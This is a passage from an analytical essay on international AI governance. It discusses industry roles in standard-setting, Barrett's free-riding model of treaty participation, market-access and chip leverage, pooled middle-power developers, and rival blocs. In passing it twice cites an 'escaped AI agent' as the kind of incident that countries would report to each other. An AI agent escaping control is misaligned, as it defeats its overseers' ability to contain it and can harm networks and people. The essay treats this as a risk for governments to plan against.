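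Companies can pay to join the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) as sector members, which lets them attend technical meetings and submit drafts, but only states vote at its main conferences. The ITU benefits from their expertise. Their lack of a vote matters less than it seems to, because most ITU technical standards pass by consensus. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies including ZTE and Dahua were drafting ITU standards for facial recognition. Developing countries often adopt such standards as policy, and a delegation without engineers may approve a text it can't really judge.

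The strictest model is the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, in force since 2005. Article 5.3 requires its parties to protect their tobacco control policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines from 2008 advise governments to meet the companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and to do so openly. They also advise against accepting any voluntary code that the industry drafts and offers as a substitute for law. A government that applied this guidance to AI could not have offered the White House accord as an alternative to legislation.

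Tobacco companies earned this treatment because they hid what they knew about smoking for decades, and because their product kills up to half of the people who keep using it. AI has large benefits, and its regulators need the developers' records. Banning all contact between regulators and developers would leave officials writing rules for systems they had never seen.

### Matching the model to the role

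| What the company does | Closest precedent | What would have to change for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gives evidence | ITU membership without a vote | Disclosure of test results and serious incidents becomes a legal duty |
| Proposes rules | ITU membership without a vote | Each proposal is public, with the company's financial interest stated |
| Writes rules | Article 5.3 for limits on risk, the ITU for testing methods | Public experts are able to check the companies' drafts |
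| Refuses a demand | The ILO's complaints procedure | A single company can complain, and courts can hear urgent cases |

AI companies should have a larger role in writing technical rules than political ones. Their engineers are well placed to draft a procedure for measuring training compute or storing an agent's logs, provided that someone independent checks it. But deciding how likely a model must be to help with a biological attack before governments forbid its release is political, because it is about how much risk the public should have to accept. Companies should answer officials' questions about that limit in public, and should not be present when officials draft it.

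The difference between technical drafting and political decisions is not always clear, because a testing procedure can make the same limit easier or harder to meet. An AI body would therefore need enough staff of its own to notice when a technical draft weakened a political decision. Governments that underfunded it would be giving companies back some control over that decision.

The ILO's voting system fits none of the four roles well, but a lesser-known provision of its constitution does fit one. An organisation of employers or workers can file a complaint that a government has failed to observe a convention it ratified, and a small committee of government, employer and worker representatives examines it. If an AI treaty required outside tests and a government told a developer to skip them for a military model, the developer could refuse and file a complaint with the treaty's organisation.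 The developer would then not be the only judge of the government's conduct. The procedure would be slow, and a government could ignore the findings. It would also not help a company in the position Anthropic was in in February, when it was defending its own terms of use and had no treaty to cite.

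## Can an agreement or body work without the United States or China?

Other countries could build a useful AI body without the United States or China, but it couldn't limit the training of frontier models, because almost all of it happens in those two countries. The body could test models already on the market, share warnings about incidents and set conditions for selling AI to its members. It could also prepare rules for the United States and China to adopt later, though they would need a reason to join.

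### Why countries stay out of good agreements

The economist Scott Barrett developed the standard theory of this problem for environmental treaties. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between states. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members do better by staying in than by leaving. The main obstacle is free riding, because a country that stays out benefits from the others' restraint without restraining itself.

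In a simple model, ten identical countries are considering a safety rule. Obeying it costs a country 7, and each country that obeys gives all ten a benefit of 2. If all ten obey, each gains 20 − 7 = 13. In a group of three, each member would lose 1, so the group would abandon the rule. In a group of four, each member would gain 8 − 7 = 1, while the six outsiders would each get 8 without obeying. A fifth country's gain would fall from 8 to 3 if it joined, so it would stay out. None of the four would leave, because the other three would then abandon the rule and the benefits would stop.

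The table shows what happens if the benefit from each country that obeys is smaller or larger.

| Benefit to every country from each one that obeys | Countries that join | Total gain | Total gain if all ten obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 52 | 130 |
| 4 | 2 | 66 | 330 |

In a ten-country example from Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, all ten countries join only when there is hardly anything to gain. When the rule is most valuable, two countries find it worth obeying by themselves, and the other eight stay out. Barrett calls it a "depressing result" that cooperation is often hardest when it would achieve the most.

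Negotiators can get every country to join a treaty by asking for less. To keep a country in a demanding treaty, the others have to threaten a punishment bigger than what that country would save by leaving. Such a punishment usually hurts the countries that impose it too, so the threat isn't believable. A small threat is enough to enforce light duties, which is why treaties with very broad membership tend to require little. Barrett also counts this as free riding, since every member does too little.

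These results depend on the models' assumptions. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) finds conditions under which large groups can hold together even when much is at stake.

A trade penalty can also change the outcome. Suppose each member in the example with a benefit of 2 closes its market to outsiders, which costs each outsider 1 per member. With four members, a fifth country gets 4 outside and 3 inside, so it stays out. With six members, a seventh gets 6 outside and 7 inside, so it joins, and the remaining three follow. The club therefore needs six members before other countries choose to join. This assumes that closing a market costs the members nothing, which is rarely true.

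The Montreal Protocol's trade bans worked this way. Barrett thinks the threat was believable mainly because members feared production of the banned chemicals would move to non-member countries, so they had their own reason to restrict trade. Most middle powers have no such reason in AI. If Norway shut out an American model, it would protect no Norwegian rival, and its companies would lose a tool they wanted.

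Real countries also differ greatly. Norway would give up nothing by promising not to train a model above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without an outside test, and the promise would protect nobody. Countries that do give something up may later withdraw if a dangerous neighbour doesn't join. More than 160 states joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but the United States, China and Russia did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia.

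Barrett criticised the Kyoto climate negotiators for arguing over emission limits while giving little thought to participation and enforcement. AI negotiators could make the same mistake if they agreed on a compute threshold before deciding what would happen to a country that ignored it.

### Access to markets

President Macron proposed a penalty of this kind in November 2026. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, he said access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call, the voluntary AI safety pledge launched that month, dpa-AFX reported. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the pledge.

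The condition would apply to any developer with customers in the participating countries, wherever it trained its models. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had already signed the call, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text lacked means of enforcement. The condition would change little for those companies unless someone checked that they kept their promises. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits the participants to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, so the participants would still have to agree on which tests a model must pass.

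Companies will meet a condition of market access if complying costs less than leaving the market. A developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in the participating countries would probably accept tests costing 3% of its revenue. It would not accept a rule that made it withhold its best model everywhere. Participating countries can therefore use market access to obtain testing and incident reports, but it is a poor way to stop a training run.

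The European Union already has such conditions in law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. In early December the power was four months old, too new for a contested case to have finished. Under a different law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission took two years to fine the social network X €120 million.

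The EU's AI Act has had less influence on other governments than its drafters hoped. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, finds that many countries that were expected to copy the Act have turned to softer rules or to deals with Washington or Beijing. Most large AI companies have accepted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but it isn't binding.

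Retaliation is a serious risk. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. After the fine on X that December, the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. A large fine on an American AI company could bring a much harsher response, and Europe would have trouble replacing American chips.

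American companies would also suffer if they lost foreign customers. After the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, Macron warned at the June 2026 G7 summit that American AI firms could lose value if access to their models could be switched off like a light (KSAT, *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI*, 2026). He called the order "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

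### Chips and the machines that make them

Governments that control chip production could constrain both American and Chinese developers, wherever they sell their models. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and South Korea has two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. If these governments blocked supplies to any country that rejected safety tests, that country's developers would struggle to expand. Chips already in data centres would keep working, though, so the pressure would build slowly.

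The Dutch government has already used this leverage, but on the side of the United States. Under heavy American pressure, it has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China. Using the leverage against American companies would be much more dangerous. ASML makes a vital part of its machines, the light source, in San Diego, and the United States claims authority over many foreign products that contain American technology. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands also depend on the United States for their defence.

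China can retaliate too. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong, European carmakers began to run short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention in November. Several supplier countries acting together could resist such pressure better than one, but they would have to agree to put AI safety ahead of a large part of their trade.

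### Building a model together

Middle powers could also build their own frontier AI developer. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, published by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, proposes that countries pool their chips, electricity, researchers and data. A few countries would start, and others would join as the arrangements matured. Sweden, for instance, could supply low-carbon electricity and researchers, while others contributed more chips or specialised data.

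Their main example is the American order of June 2026. Ten days before it, Anthropic had given organisations including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5, which they could use to find weaknesses in their own software. After the order, they lost access until July. A shared developer would give its members a model that no foreign government could withdraw, and a say in its training.

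A shared developer could show that a safer way of training works, but OpenAI and its Chinese rivals would not have to copy it. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey accept that a partnership wouldn't automatically favour safety. It might become another competitor, especially if its members judged it by how quickly it caught up.

Europe has about a tenth as much working AI computing power as the United States, by their figures, and they expect a large gap to remain until 2030. The partnership would have to buy most of its chips from Nvidia, so the United States could slow it by restricting exports. They hope to combine data centres in different countries through distributed training, which splits one training run across several sites. Nobody has yet demonstrated the newest methods at the scale of the largest models. If these methods work, they will also make secret training runs harder to find.

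European governments and companies have begun to pool some resources, though mainly to compete. *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that eight companies promised joint projects on 3 December, including computing capacity from Mistral and ASML. Another 80 companies proposed about 30 projects worth a little over €3 billion in total. By comparison, the biggest cloud companies were expected to spend $527 billion worldwide in 2026, according to an industry estimate cited by Wilkinson and colleagues.

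### A small club or the whole UN

The International Energy Agency, set up after the Arab oil embargo, started small. It had sixteen founding members in November 1974, and France stayed out until 1992. The agency now has more than thirty members, and China and India take part as associates without the full duties of membership.

But the United States proposed the energy agency and was its largest member, so it is a weak precedent for a club without a great power. The agency's task was also easier than restraining AI developers, because its members could protect each other by sharing their own oil, whatever the exporters did. Members of an AI club could similarly protect each other by sharing warnings about incidents. A hospital in Canada benefits from a Dutch report about an escaped AI agent even if the United States and China report nothing. But if the club restrained only its members' developers,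 a dangerous training run outside the club could still harm its members.

A UN process would include the countries that smaller groups tend to leave out. Singapore's foreign minister suggested a UN framework convention on AI, arguing that the UN is the only top-level institution with universal membership, The Irish Times reported. Secretary-General Guterres called for a multilateral framework at Bridgetown, but he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep pushing for it.

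If the UN waits for consensus, the United States can delay or weaken the text. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that such talks tend to settle on whatever the least willing government will accept. If the majority goes ahead without the great powers, it may get a strong text that doesn't apply to them. In 2017, 122 governments voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it or given up a weapon because of it.

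A small club of countries is the better start for testing and incident reports, because its members would benefit immediately. It should be open to any country that accepts the same duties, and should help poorer countries pay for their own testers. Otherwise those countries would be accepting rules that richer ones had written. The UN could later adopt methods that worked in the club. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) prefer the more modest approach of strengthening existing institutions and getting them to work together, because rivalry between states makes ambitious cooperation unlikely.

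### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may require a crisis. They argue that the United States has no reason to restrict its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights. A disaster could lead both countries to reconsider. The Chernobyl nuclear accident happened in April 1986, and by September governments had agreed a convention requiring countries to report such accidents. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter international rules for banks.

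They don't want a crisis, but they recommend that governments prepare for one by drafting treaty texts, agreeing on red lines, giving AI safety institutes formal emergency roles and setting up private channels with each other. Chatham House observes that crises more often activate existing mechanisms than create new ones. Chernobyl fits this pattern well, because the IAEA already existed and had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before.

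The obvious objection to waiting is that people would be harmed first, and some harms from AI might be impossible to reverse. An agreement signed after a model leaked, for example, could not undo the leak. A crisis could also make the United States and China less willing to cooperate if each blamed the other, or if one thought a more powerful model was its best defence. Rules written in a panic can also be bad and still last for decades.

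Even a huge crisis may not produce much agreement. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but members of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, after the United States had begun leaving the organisation.

The AI incidents of summer 2026, which came after the Chatham House paper, were a much smaller test. Within four months of the attack on Hugging Face, governments had held a Security Council meeting, agreed on an American-Chinese incident channel and launched the Paris Call, but none of these steps legally bound any developer. The United States and China probably wouldn't accept inspections without a worse incident, and a very large disaster might come too late for inspections to help.

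### Rival blocs

The United States leads its own coalition, Pax Silica, which aims to secure the AI supply chain, including minerals and chips, and make its members less dependent on China. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* counts 24 countries that have signed the coalition's founding declaration, which is not a binding treaty. Taiwan takes part but has not signed. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other participants signed a further declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The new declaration sets out plans for working groups on subjects including "pro-innovation" policy, AI security and supply chains.

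China leads the World AI Cooperation Organization, and the United States leads Pax Silica. Each group could develop its own tests and refuse to trust the other's results. Countries in between might then have to choose a side to get chips or models. A government that depended on Pax Silica for chips might also hesitate to join an inspectorate that Washington opposed.

Some countries in each bloc still support initiatives outside it. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the November declaration and the Finnish-Norwegian call for an international institution. Norway, which helped launch that call, had joined Pax Silica by June (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). Kazakhstan supports both the call and China's organisation.

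Rival groups can still share technical rules. During the Cold War, Western countries ran satellite communications through Intelsat and the Soviet bloc had Intersputnik, but both sides coordinated their radio frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union because interference would have disrupted everyone's signals. Rival blocs could have a similar common interest in sharing AI incident reports, since each would want to know about an escaped AI agent before the agent damaged its networks.

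Two blocs could make a bargain easier to enforce. Barrett notes that two parties who expect to keep dealing with each other can sustain cooperation by responding to each other's behaviour, while full cooperation among three or more may be impossible to sustain. But enforcing a bargain this way would require each bloc to control its members, and Pax Silica's declaration gives the United States no such authority.

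### What the others could do by themselves

A body without the United States or China could start by testing models that anyone can obtain. It could download open Chinese models and study them in depth, and buy access to American ones. Member governments could share the cost of testing, publish the results and refuse to buy models that fail. They could also require any company that sells to them to report incidents, and write into law the independent public assessments that participants backed at the Paris talks, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026).

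The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows that a body can do a lot before the great powers fully commit. The treaty can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and the United States and China are among those that haven't. Its organisation nevertheless runs about 300 monitoring stations and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The two countries did help by signing the treaty and hosting stations.

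A monitoring station in Finland or Kenya could not detect a training run in Texas or Inner Mongolia. A body without the United States and China could look for large data centres in satellite images, but it could not count their chips or read their records. It could examine an unreleased model only if the developer allowed it. If its testers found a serious danger in a model already on sale, member countries could ban the model at home, but the developer could continue training its successor.

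If the United States joined without China, inspectors could examine most of the leading developers, but Washington would be unlikely to accept limits that Chinese companies could ignore. If China joined without the United States, the body could learn a great deal about Chinese models but would have no authority over the more advanced American companies.
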